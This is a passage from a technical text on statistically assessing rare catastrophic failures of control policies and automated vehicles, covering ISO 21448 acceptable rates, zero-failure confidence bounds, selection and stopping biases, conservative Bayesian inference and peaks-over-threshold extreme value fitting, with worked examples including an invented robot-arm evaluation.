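The EU figure comes from accident data, and ISO 21448 also starts from what human drivers do. The current edition, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a system's specification or performance falls short. In its example, a car's emergency braking activates unnecessarily, perhaps because of a radar echo from a manhole cover, and the car behind hits it. The standard then has to specify how often unintended braking may occur.

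Betschinske and colleagues describe how to derive an acceptable rate of unintended braking from the benchmark that it should be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. Dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions, A, gives the average distance between collisions. If cars in a country travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 such collisions, M/A is 2 million kilometres, and the system may brake without cause at most once in that distance. The standard suggests using a high estimate of M and a low estimate of A, which makes the requirement stricter, and allows a further safety factor.

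Not every unintended braking leads to a collision, so this criterion is cautious. The standard therefore offers a refinement:

acceptable rate of harm = rate of unintended braking × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe outcome),

where the probabilities are, in turn, that the situation could lead to harm, that nobody can avert it, and that the outcome is severe enough to count. In the 2019 version, ISO estimated the chance of a collision by simulation. Two cars travel at the same speed, the front one brakes for no reason, and the gap between them and the second driver's reaction time vary at random. If one unintended braking in 50 ended in a collision, the acceptable rate in the example above would rise to one in 40,000 kilometres.

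That refinement removes most of the caution, which was a reason for accepting the benchmark. The system's collisions add to those that humans still cause. ISO's aim is that the user faces no more risk of a rear-end collision than in a car without the system, so the system must cause no more collisions than it prevents. If it prevents 40% of rear-end collisions, it may cause one per 5 million kilometres, not one per 2 million. With one collision per 50 unintended brakings, the limit becomes one unintended braking per 100,000 kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the benchmark neglects the collisions such systems cannot prevent, and suggest adding a factor to account for them.

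The premise that society accepts the existing rate is also disputable. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, advises manufacturers that they may take into account society's particularly low acceptance of crashes involving automated vehicles. An average over all human drivers also includes drunk and distracted ones. Under the EU rules, manufacturers should consider the performance of competent and careful drivers where data exist, but JRC observes that the indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours does not reflect that performance. It is also difficult to match crash data to the conditions in which a system will operate, and databases record severity differently. The EU rules also call for comparisons with manual driving both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so that an improvement on motorways cannot hide a deterioration at crossings.

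Putze and colleagues object to the refinement's arithmetic. It takes probabilities from field data and treats them as independent of the system, but they change if the car brakes harder or drives in denser traffic. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several may lead to the same injury. If ten behaviours are each allowed the full acceptable rate, together they can cause up to ten times the acceptable harm. Putze and colleagues therefore sum the probabilities of all known combinations of trigger, behaviour and hazardous event, which gives an upper bound on the total if the list is complete.

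## What counting violations in a finite number of episodes can show

Once the event and the acceptable rate are settled, the simplest test is to run the policy and count catastrophic violations. The count is often zero. The true rate may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high, because a policy that fails often would probably have failed at least once during the test.

### The bound after a clean record

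Suppose a policy has probability p of a catastrophic violation in each episode, and episodes are independent. The chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

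| Episodes, all without a violation | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Return period of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 34 episodes |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% | 67 episodes |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 334 episodes |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 20,000 episodes |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 million episodes |

Testing a policy against a target of one violation in 20,000 episodes therefore takes about 60,000 episodes without a violation. At 1,000 steps each, that is 60 million steps, or 60 times as many as Tetteh and Fleming used to train their policies.

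*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a system with a rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a record this clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

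OQ-SAC never went over budget in 200 HalfCheetah episodes. According to the table, this shows only that the policy goes over budget less often than about once in 67 episodes. A policy that goes over once in 100 episodes on average would still have a 13% chance of staying within budget in all 200.

### When violations occur

If the test produces k violations, the same reasoning gives the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval. It is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations has fallen to 5%:

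the sum over i from 0 to k of (n choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05.

With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains. For other values, software solves the equation numerically.

| Violations | Upper bound after 1,000 episodes | Episodes needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 6,294 |
| 3 | 0.77% | 7,752 |

OQ-SAC's policy for Walker2d went over budget in one of its 200 episodes, which weakens the bound only from one in 67 to one in 43.

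The interval also has a lower end, the value of p at which the chance of k or more violations is 5%. After one violation in 1,000 episodes, the return period could be from about 210 to 19,500 episodes. Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves 2.5% at each end. If there were no violations, its upper limit is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 violations, so for an event that happens once in 1,000 episodes, the evaluator would have to run about 96,000 episodes.

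For a system that runs continuously, exposure is measured as a time or distance T, and the Poisson distribution replaces the binomial. If events arrive independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rT), and the 95% upper bound on r after a test with no events is again about 3/T. After k events, the bound is λ/T, where λ is the expected number of events for which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%. λ is 4.74 for one event and 6.30 for two.

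If a car may brake without cause at most once in 100,000 kilometres, it must drive 300,000 kilometres without doing so to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the ISO 21448 example uses 67% confidence, which reduces the distance to about 111,000 kilometres. A car exactly at the limit would pass this shorter test about one time in three.

### Three policies are not an algorithm

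Researchers often train an algorithm from several random seeds and pool the evaluation episodes. Suppose each of three policies completes 100 episodes without a violation. The 300 clean episodes give an upper bound of 1% on the average violation rate of those three policies. For any one of them, the bound is still 2.95%. Neither bound applies to a fourth policy trained from a new seed, because the episodes come from only three training runs.

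A claim about the algorithm has to be based on a count of training runs. Even if three runs out of three are good, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider how much to trust a new product when every earlier product of the same development method has succeeded. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method, they put the probability of another success after n successes at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three good runs, that probability is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that the next run is bad.

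If Tetteh and Fleming had trained only three of their five OQ-SAC policies for Walker2d, they would have had a 40% chance of missing the one that was not tail-safe.

An evaluator who wants to certify a policy for use should spend the episodes on that policy and limit the claim to it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly requires that the software version tested be the one in the reliability claim. To show instead that at most 5% of training runs turn out badly, an evaluator needs 59 good runs out of 59, with enough episodes in each to establish that it is good.

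### Choosing a checkpoint on the test episodes

Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the policy, and researchers keep the one that performs best. Suppose they save 20, each with a true violation rate of 3%, and test each for 100 episodes. Each checkpoint has a 4.8% chance of showing no violations. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 62%. The researchers would then report a rate below 2.95% for a policy whose true rate is 3%. Selecting the best checkpoint therefore raises the risk of error from the intended 5% to 62%.

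Using the same starting layouts for every checkpoint makes the results more alike and usually reduces this inflation, but it also favours checkpoints that happen to suit those layouts. Tetteh and Fleming's comparison of training budgets has this problem. They tried three budgets per method, chose the tail-safe policy with the highest return, and reported its tail cost on the same 100 episodes they had used to choose it. With three candidates the bias is probably small, and they use the result only to show that such policies exist.

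The best remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and test it once on another set with new seeds. Alternatively, one can divide the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 checkpoints, the bound becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/100), or 5.8%, regardless of how the checkpoints' results depend on one another. Bringing the bound back to 3% would take about 200 episodes per checkpoint, or 2,000 more in total, while a fresh test of the chosen checkpoint takes only 100 more.

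### Stopping when the record looks clean

Ending a test early does no harm if no violations have occurred, because the shorter record only gives a weaker bound. But continuing after a violation until the estimated rate looks acceptable again makes the result unreliable.

An evaluator wants to show that a policy fails less than once per 1,000 episodes on average, but its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The evaluator plans to run 2,995 episodes and pass the policy if there are no violations, which gives it a 5% chance of passing. If there is a violation, the evaluator extends the test to 4,742 episodes and accepts one, then to 6,294 and accepts two, continuing down the table. Each test would be valid on its own, but allowing extensions raises the chance of a pass to 7.6% after one extension and 10.8% after three. With no limit on extensions, the policy is certain to pass eventually,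 though it may take an enormous number of episodes.

Discarding the record after each violation is worse. Every restart gives the policy another 5% chance of passing, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed. Even a repair may not justify a restart, because it may not have worked. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall a 1997 argument by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In their example, a program needs 4,602 successes in a row to support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. After one failure it needs 9,229 demands in total, which is more than a restart would require if the failure came within the first 4,602. A retrained neural network may differ too much from its predecessor for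 the old successes to count. The evaluator should then start again but report how many earlier versions failed the test, since trying versions until one passes also selects on the result.

The usual remedy is to fix the number of episodes and the permitted number of violations before seeing any results. For a bound of one in 1,000, a valid plan is to run 4,742 episodes and allow one violation.

Sequential tests are more flexible. In Wald's version, the evaluator specifies two failure rates, repeatedly compares how probable the observed results are under each, and stops when the ratio of the two probabilities crosses one of two limits set beforehand. Betschinske and colleagues see the main advantage as the ability to continue after a violation, rather than a shorter minimum test. They also warn that both rates must be no higher than the requirement allows, because otherwise an unacceptable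 system can pass more often than the stated error rate suggests. One published proposal for road tests does not meet this condition.

### The limits of testing

Even a faultless test runs into the arithmetic of 3/n when the acceptable rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini examined this for civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By their account the limit isn't excessive: it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. However, an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the probability of another t hours without failure at

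t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Before giving even odds that the next billion hours will be failure-free, an observer must first see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the expected wait for a single failure if its probability were one in a billion per ten-hour flight. The wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They made an exception for slow systems that can be tested much faster than real time. If a program receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait is only 16 days.

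Running three million episodes is practical for many simulated policies but may be impractical for real-time systems. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 3 billion steps, which a simulator running at 100,000 steps per second would finish in about eight hours. A physical robot with 100-second episodes would need nine and a half years. The simulated result only bounds failures in the simulator, so it leaves out any that the simulator cannot produce.

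Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driving in 2016. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

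On a safety mailing list in December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what can justify putting a vehicle into mass use. A fleet of 100,000 cars can show that a vehicle has been safe only after someone has approved the vehicle for mass use. His objection applies to any policy whose test data come from its own deployment.

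### Adding what one knew before the test

Testers always know something about a system beforehand, and Bayesian inference can take that knowledge into account. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test record. But few people can justify a whole distribution. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the test has no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have chosen only for mathematical convenience.

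Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In their version, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p that the test is meant to establish. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. After a clean record, this prior puts the probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. The confidence that the rate is below p after n clean episodes is then at least

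θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The table shows the formula's results for a limit of one violation in 20,000 episodes and a goal 100 times stricter. The classical test needs about 59,900 episodes without a violation.

| Prior confidence that the policy meets the goal | Clean episodes needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 103,900 |
| 50% | 59,500 |
| 90% | 15,100 |
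| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for driving. Their method needs 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%, compared with 275 million for the classical method. The saving comes entirely from the prior. In the last row of the table, for example, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test. No number of clean episodes can support a limit stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

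The method requires much more testing after a failure. With 90% prior confidence and one death, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad show that even without failures, replacing a uniform prior with a few partial statements consistent with it can raise the number of test demands required about tenfold, from 4,602 to 46,861. They also stress that the worst-case prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may be optimistic for another.

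The prior confidence needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. A robot's independent emergency brake might also provide that basis. Prior confidence is harder to justify for a neural network policy on its own. Good results from earlier training runs justify 90% confidence in a rate of one failure per 2 million episodes only if someone tested those runs to that standard.

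Confidence in one version also transfers poorly to the next. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that version B is at least as safe. B still needs 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, B needs 170 million miles, more than A needed, because the assessor has no direct belief that B meets the engineering goal. Betschinske and colleagues note that there is no standard way to turn experience with similar systems into a prior, and recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is one.

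A more recent approach gets much of its evidence from use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators deploy a system in stages and use conservative Bayesian bounds to predict safe operation over a limited period ahead. Small early stages limit the harm if the system is less safe than hoped, and each safe stage helps justify a somewhat larger one. People exposed in the early stages still face a risk that testing has not ruled out.

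## Fitting a model to the worst episodes

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, but a count of violations leaves them out. How quickly they become rarer as severity rises is evidence of how often an episode will be more severe than any seen so far.

For the robot arm that touches objects all day and must never crush one, the severity score is the peak contact force in each episode, in newtons (N). In an invented evaluation of 2,000 episodes, the force exceeds 40 N in 100 episodes, 60 N in 21, 80 N in 6 and 100 N in 2, with a maximum of 112 N. So 21% of the episodes above 40 N also exceed 60 N, 29% of those exceed 80 N, and a third of those exceed 100 N. The rising share hints at a tail that declines more slowly than an exponential, although the last figure comes from only six episodes. An exponential decline would give a constant share at each step, and a share that shrank towards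 zero would suggest a ceiling on the force.

Road-safety researchers use the same reasoning because crash records take years to accumulate. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds and recorded the smallest time to collision in each conflict between vehicles. They negated these times so that a crash had a score of zero or more, then fitted a tail model to the conflicts and used it to estimate the probability of a crash.

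The method assumes that near misses and catastrophes have related causes. If the arm's moderate knocks come from clumsy approaches, but it crushes objects only when a force sensor freezes, the knocks are no help in estimating how often the sensor freezes.

### The theorem and the generalized Pareto distribution

Let X be an episode's severity score and u a threshold. An episode with X above u is an exceedance, and X − u is its excess. The distribution of the excesses is

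F_u(y) = P(X − u ≤ y, given that X > u).

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s, identifies the shape that this distribution approaches as the threshold rises. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, state it as follows. Under a condition on the distribution of X, there is a positive scale σ, which depends on u, such that

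the largest difference between F_u(y) and G(y) over all y tends to 0 as u approaches the upper end of the distribution,

where G is the generalized Pareto distribution:

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ is not zero, and G(y) = 1 − e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0.

The condition is that, as n grows, the largest of n independent scores can be shifted and rescaled so that its distribution approaches a fixed one that isn't concentrated at a single point. Most continuous textbook distributions meet this condition. The geometric distribution, which takes only whole numbers, does not, and neither does a distribution whose tail shrinks as slowly as 1/ln x.

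The theorem does for extremes roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. The evaluator only needs to know that the distribution of contact force meets the condition and that u is high enough, not the distribution's full form. The theorem doesn't specify how high u must be.

The shape parameter ξ determines what happens far above the threshold:

- **Below zero**, the excess cannot be larger than −σ/ξ, so severity has a ceiling. A uniform distribution, such as a score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, has ξ = −1.
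- **At zero**, the tail is exponential. Every further σ of excess reduces the number of remaining episodes by the same factor, about 2.7. The exponential distribution itself is the standard example.
- **Above zero**, the tail declines like a power of the excess and has no ceiling. Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/4.

The next table shows how much the shape matters when σ is 12 N.

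| ξ | Largest possible excess | Excesses above 24 N | Excesses above 48 N | Excesses above 96 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 60 N | 7.8% | 0.03% | None |
| 0 | No limit | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | No limit | 18.6% | 5.3% | 0.84% |

At 24 N, the largest share is less than 2.5 times the smallest. At 96 N, the heavy tail has 25 times as many excesses as the exponential one, and the bounded tail has none. If ξ is 1/2 or more, the variance of the excesses is infinite. If ξ is 1 or more, their mean is also infinite and CVaR does not exist. Such heavy tails are unusual. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) consider values of ξ between −0.5 and 0.25 reasonable for most environmental measurements, and values near 1 realistic only for certain financial and network data.

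At any threshold used in practice, the best-fitting ξ can differ from its limiting value. The normal distribution has a limiting ξ of 0, but when Belzile and Davison fitted ten million normal exceedances, they got −0.12 for the top 10% of the distribution and −0.09 for the top 1%. A negative estimate therefore doesn't prove that severity has a ceiling. The fits still matched the true quantiles closely down to tail probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

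Fixing ξ at its theoretical limit can produce a larger error than using the best-fitting value. The lognormal distribution, the exponential of a normal variable, also has a limiting ξ of zero. Using the top fifth of the distribution, Belzile and Davison found a best-fitting ξ of 0.28, which overestimated the level exceeded once in 1,000 draws by about 3%. Setting ξ to zero gave an estimate of half the true level.

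### Block maxima

An older method, block maxima, divides the episodes into blocks of equal size and keeps only the worst episode of each. If the blocks are large, these maxima approximately follow the generalized extreme-value distribution:

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − b)/a]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here b sets the location and a the scale, while ξ is the same shape parameter as in the generalized Pareto distribution.

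The method can discard a lot of relevant data. Suppose the evaluator splits the arm's 2,000 episodes into 40 blocks of 50. If the 100 exceedances are scattered at random, about 37 blocks contain at least one. The method therefore keeps about 37 exceedances, discards the other 63, and adds three block maxima below 40 N.

*A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) reports that neither method is better in general for independent data. Which one converges faster depends on the underlying distribution. When both converge at the same rate, block maxima usually give estimates with a smaller variance but a larger bias.

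Block maxima are the natural choice when only the maxima were recorded, for instance if a robot's log stores only the worst event of each day. Bücher and Zhou also prefer them for estimating return levels when successive observations depend on one another, because peaks over threshold then needs a separate estimate of how strongly extremes cluster. For independent episodes with a complete record, peaks over threshold is usually better because it uses every severe episode. Liu and colleagues chose it for their traffic conflicts because earlier studies had found it more effective.

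The arm's evaluation uses elements of both. Peak force is the maximum over the steps of an episode, so a collision that lasts 30 steps enters the data once.

### Choosing the threshold

Peaks over threshold has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u.
2. Subtract u from every score above it to obtain the excesses.
3. Estimate ξ and σ from the excesses.
4. Check the fit, and choose another threshold if it is poor.

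The first step, choosing the threshold, is the hardest. At a threshold of 10 N, most of the arm's exceedances would be ordinary grips, so the fitted tail would mainly describe how firmly the arm holds things. Extra episodes wouldn't correct this bias. At 80 N, the estimate would have high variance because the evaluator would have six excesses from which to estimate two parameters, and another 2,000 episodes could give a very different answer. The aim is to find the lowest threshold above which the generalized Pareto distribution fits reasonably well.

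Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016) mention two rules of thumb in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*: taking the top 10% of the data, or taking as many exceedances as the square root of the sample size. For the arm, these give 200 and 45 exceedances. Belzile and Davison object to fixed percentages because the share of data above the threshold should shrink as the sample grows. They also recommend a minimum of about 20 exceedances.

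#### Mean-excess and stability plots

Both traditional plots use a property called threshold stability. If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, then so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u).

A mean-excess plot shows the average excess over v for a range of thresholds. If the model holds and ξ is below 1, that average is

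[σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v. The line slopes upwards for a heavy tail, is flat for an exponential one and slopes downwards if there is a ceiling. The evaluator looks for the threshold above which the plot becomes straight.

That can be hard with the arm's data. With the values estimated below, ξ = 0.1 and σ = 12 at 40 N, the mean excess should rise from 13.3 N at a threshold of 40 N to 17.8 N at 80 N. But an average of six excesses over 80 N has a standard error of about 8 N, so the plot could easily slope downward.

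A parameter-stability plot shows the estimate of ξ, with a confidence interval, at each threshold. Analysts usually choose the lowest threshold whose estimate is consistent with those at all higher thresholds. This choice also takes judgement, because neighbouring estimates share most of their data and so tend to move together, and the intervals widen as the threshold rises.

A well-known difficult case is a record of 154 storm flows on the River Nidd in England. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) reports that low thresholds give a ξ of about 0.5, which means a very heavy tail, while high thresholds give about −0.5, which means a tail with an upper limit. Belzile and Davison point out that even a stable plot does not show that the model fits, so the evaluator still has to compare the fitted tail with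 the data.

#### Automated tests

Bader and colleagues wanted to map extreme rainfall at hundreds of weather stations, too many to inspect by eye. Their procedure tests how well the generalized Pareto distribution fits at a series of rising thresholds. They recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the distance between the data and the fitted distribution and gives extra weight to the tails. In their simulations, it was usually the best of four tests at detecting a poor fit.

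Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the model is correct. It is tempting to begin at the lowest threshold and stop at the first p-value above 0.05. But a test with little power to detect a poor fit may pass a threshold that is too low by chance. Bader and colleagues therefore combine the p-values with a rule called ForwardStop. It finds the largest k for which

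the average of −ln(1 − p) over the first k thresholds is at most 0.05,

rejects those k thresholds and selects the next one.

Suppose the arm's tests at 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 N give p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.55. Stopping at the first p-value above 0.05 would select 35 N. ForwardStop's running averages are 0.001, 0.011, 0.035, 0.154 and 0.283, so it rejects the first three thresholds and selects 40 N. It rejects 35 N because the low p-values at 25 and 30 N pull down the running average there.

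The rule is guaranteed to limit false rejections only if the tests are independent, but these tests reuse the same excesses. Bader and colleagues acknowledge this and use simulations to show that the errors remain reasonable. Belzile and Davison agree that the distortion seems small, but found the procedure extremely sensitive to rounding. Rounding changed how often it selected the lowest threshold by about 57% on average. An evaluator whose force sensor reports whole newtons should therefore simulate rounded data when calculating the p-values.

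#### Carrying the uncertainty forward

Murphy and colleagues choose the threshold by how well the fitted model reproduces the data's quantiles. For each candidate, they draw 100 bootstrap samples by resampling the excesses with replacement. They fit the generalized Pareto distribution to each sample and average the absolute difference between the fitted and observed quantiles at 500 evenly spaced probabilities. They then choose the candidate with the smallest average over all 100 samples. A low threshold scores badly if the model has the wrong shape for the excesses. Raising the threshold leaves fewer excesses to fit, and a threshold that is too high scores badly because the fits vary widely.

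Their second contribution is a way to account for uncertainty about the threshold, which analysts usually treat as known even though a slightly different dataset might have led to a different choice. Murphy and colleagues resample the entire dataset 200 times and choose a new threshold each time. From each resulting fit, they simulate 200 sets of excesses and refit the model to each set. The spread of the 40,000 estimates reflects uncertainty about the threshold as well as about ξ and σ.

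Ignoring uncertainty about the threshold can make intervals much too narrow. In one test on simulated datasets of 1,000 values, with about 280 above the true threshold, intervals meant to contain the true quantile 95% of the time did so only 79% to 83% of the time when the threshold was treated as known. Including threshold uncertainty raised this to between 94% and 95% and made the intervals roughly 50% to 60% wider.

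The method worked less well on normally distributed data, for which no realistic threshold is high enough to remove the bias. With 2,000 values, the same as the number of episodes in the arm, the new method's intervals for the level exceeded once in 200,000 draws contained the true value 76% of the time, compared with 51% when the threshold was treated as known. The resampling accounts for uncertainty about which threshold to use, but it cannot correct a bias that all the candidate thresholds share.

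The method's advantage in choosing thresholds may also come partly from the data used to test it. Its largest gains over competing methods came in simulations where the distribution jumped abruptly at the true threshold. Belzile and Davison consider such jumps unrealistic, because real data usually change gradually from ordinary to extreme and have no "correct" threshold. In their comparison, which used mostly smooth distributions, the method still performed well, but no method was best in every case.

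The choice of threshold matters more the further the evaluator extrapolates. Belzile and Davison applied 14 threshold-selection methods to summer rainfall in Padua. The selected thresholds ranged from 14 to 53 mm, which left between 663 and 34 exceedances, and the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Yet all the estimates of the daily rainfall exceeded once in 100 years lay between 108 and 125 mm. The record covers 139 summers, so a 100-year event is within its range. For rarer events beyond that range, the different values of ξ would make the estimates diverge.

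### Estimating ξ and σ

At a threshold of 40 N, the arm has 100 excesses, with a mean of 13.33 N and a variance of 222.2 N². The two main ways to fit the model are maximum likelihood and the method of moments.

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable. The density of the generalized Pareto distribution is

g(y) = (1/σ)(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ − 1),

so for k excesses y₁, …, y_k, the logarithm of the likelihood is

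−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × the sum of ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

When ξ is zero, the log-likelihood becomes −k ln σ minus the sum of the excesses divided by σ. The maximum over ξ and σ has no closed formula, so software searches for it numerically. The search must keep every 1 + ξyᵢ/σ positive, so when ξ is negative, the ceiling must stay above the largest excess. The search must also avoid ξ below −1, where the likelihood can grow without limit as the ceiling approaches the largest excess. The usual standard errors apply when ξ is above −1/2.

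The method of moments needs only the mean m and the variance s² of the excesses. A generalized Pareto distribution has mean σ/(1 − ξ) and variance σ²/[(1 − ξ)²(1 − 2ξ)]. Setting these equal to m and s² and solving gives the estimator that Davar and colleagues describe, which one can write as

ξ = ½(1 − m²/s²) and σ = ½m(1 + m²/s²).

For the arm, m²/s² = 177.8/222.2 = 0.8. Hence

ξ = ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 and σ = ½ × 13.33 × 1.8 = 12 N.

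The ratio m²/s² equals 1 for an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The arm's excesses are somewhat more spread out than that, so ξ is slightly above zero.

The estimator works only if ξ is below 1/2, because otherwise the true variance is infinite and the sample variance does not converge to a finite value. Since m²/s² is always positive, the estimate is below 1/2 even when this condition fails, for example when the true ξ is 0.8. An estimate close to 1/2 is therefore a reason to switch to maximum likelihood.

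Squaring the excesses also gives the largest one a lot of influence. Without the 112 N episode, the estimate of ξ would fall from 0.10 to 0.07. If that episode had peaked at 142 N instead, the estimate would be 0.15. An evaluator should repeat the fit without the worst episode to see how much the estimate depends on it, but should report the fit that includes it.

A third method, Hill's estimator, averages the logarithms of the largest scores relative to the threshold. Because it always gives a positive ξ, it assumes a heavy tail and is a poor choice for severity scores that may have a ceiling. For the Padua rainfall, Belzile and Davison found that it generally gave a higher ξ than maximum likelihood.

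### Checking the fit

The standard check is a quantile plot. The evaluator sorts the k excesses and plots the i-th smallest against the value that the fitted model assigns to the probability p = i/(k + 1):

(σ/ξ)[(1 − p)^(−ξ) − 1].

If the model fits, the points lie close to the diagonal. For the arm, the model predicts a median exceedance of 48.6 N, a ninetieth percentile of 71 N and a maximum of about 110 N among the 100 exceedances. The observed maximum was 112 N, which falls almost exactly on the diagonal.

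That agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Even if the fitted model were exactly right, the highest force among 100 exceedances would fall between 87 and 195 N in 95% of evaluations, so a maximum of 90 or 190 N would also have been consistent with the model. The plot therefore needs tolerance bounds. The evaluator can obtain them by simulating many sets of 100 excesses from the fitted model, refitting the model to each set and recording how far the points stray from the diagonal. The bounds are narrow at the lower end, where there are many points, and wide at the upper end, which matters most for safety.

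A formal test has the same weakness. The next table compares the arm's data with the fitted model and an exponential tail that has the same mean excess.

| Peak force | Episodes observed | Expected with ξ = 0.1 | Expected with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 N | 21 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Above 80 N | 6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Above 100 N | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Above 160 N | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The two models' predictions differ by less than one episode wherever there are data, so no reasonable test could distinguish between them on this evidence. Beyond 160 N, however, one predicts eight times as many episodes as the other. A goodness-of-fit test can only compare the model with the excesses that occurred, and 79 of the arm's 100 excesses are below 20 N.

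Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, point out that when a test fails to reject the generalized Pareto distribution, this doesn't show that the excesses follow it. To prove that the estimated CVaR converges to the true one, they separately assume that the tail is exactly generalized Pareto, and a test result can't replace that assumption.

The choice of threshold can make a passed test even weaker evidence of a good fit. A higher threshold leaves fewer excesses, so the test loses power and the p-value may rise even if the fit is no better. If the evaluator chose the threshold because the model passed there, passing the same test on the same data adds no further evidence.

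A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the model fails at every threshold that leaves enough excesses, the evaluator should not extrapolate from it. In that case, Pérez Mendoza and Godin use the ordinary average of the worst observed losses. An evaluator estimating the rate of catastrophic violations can fall back on the bound from counting.

### How uncertain the shape remains

For maximum likelihood, the standard error of ξ in large samples is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. With ξ = 0.1 and 100 exceedances, it is

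1.1/√100 = 0.11.

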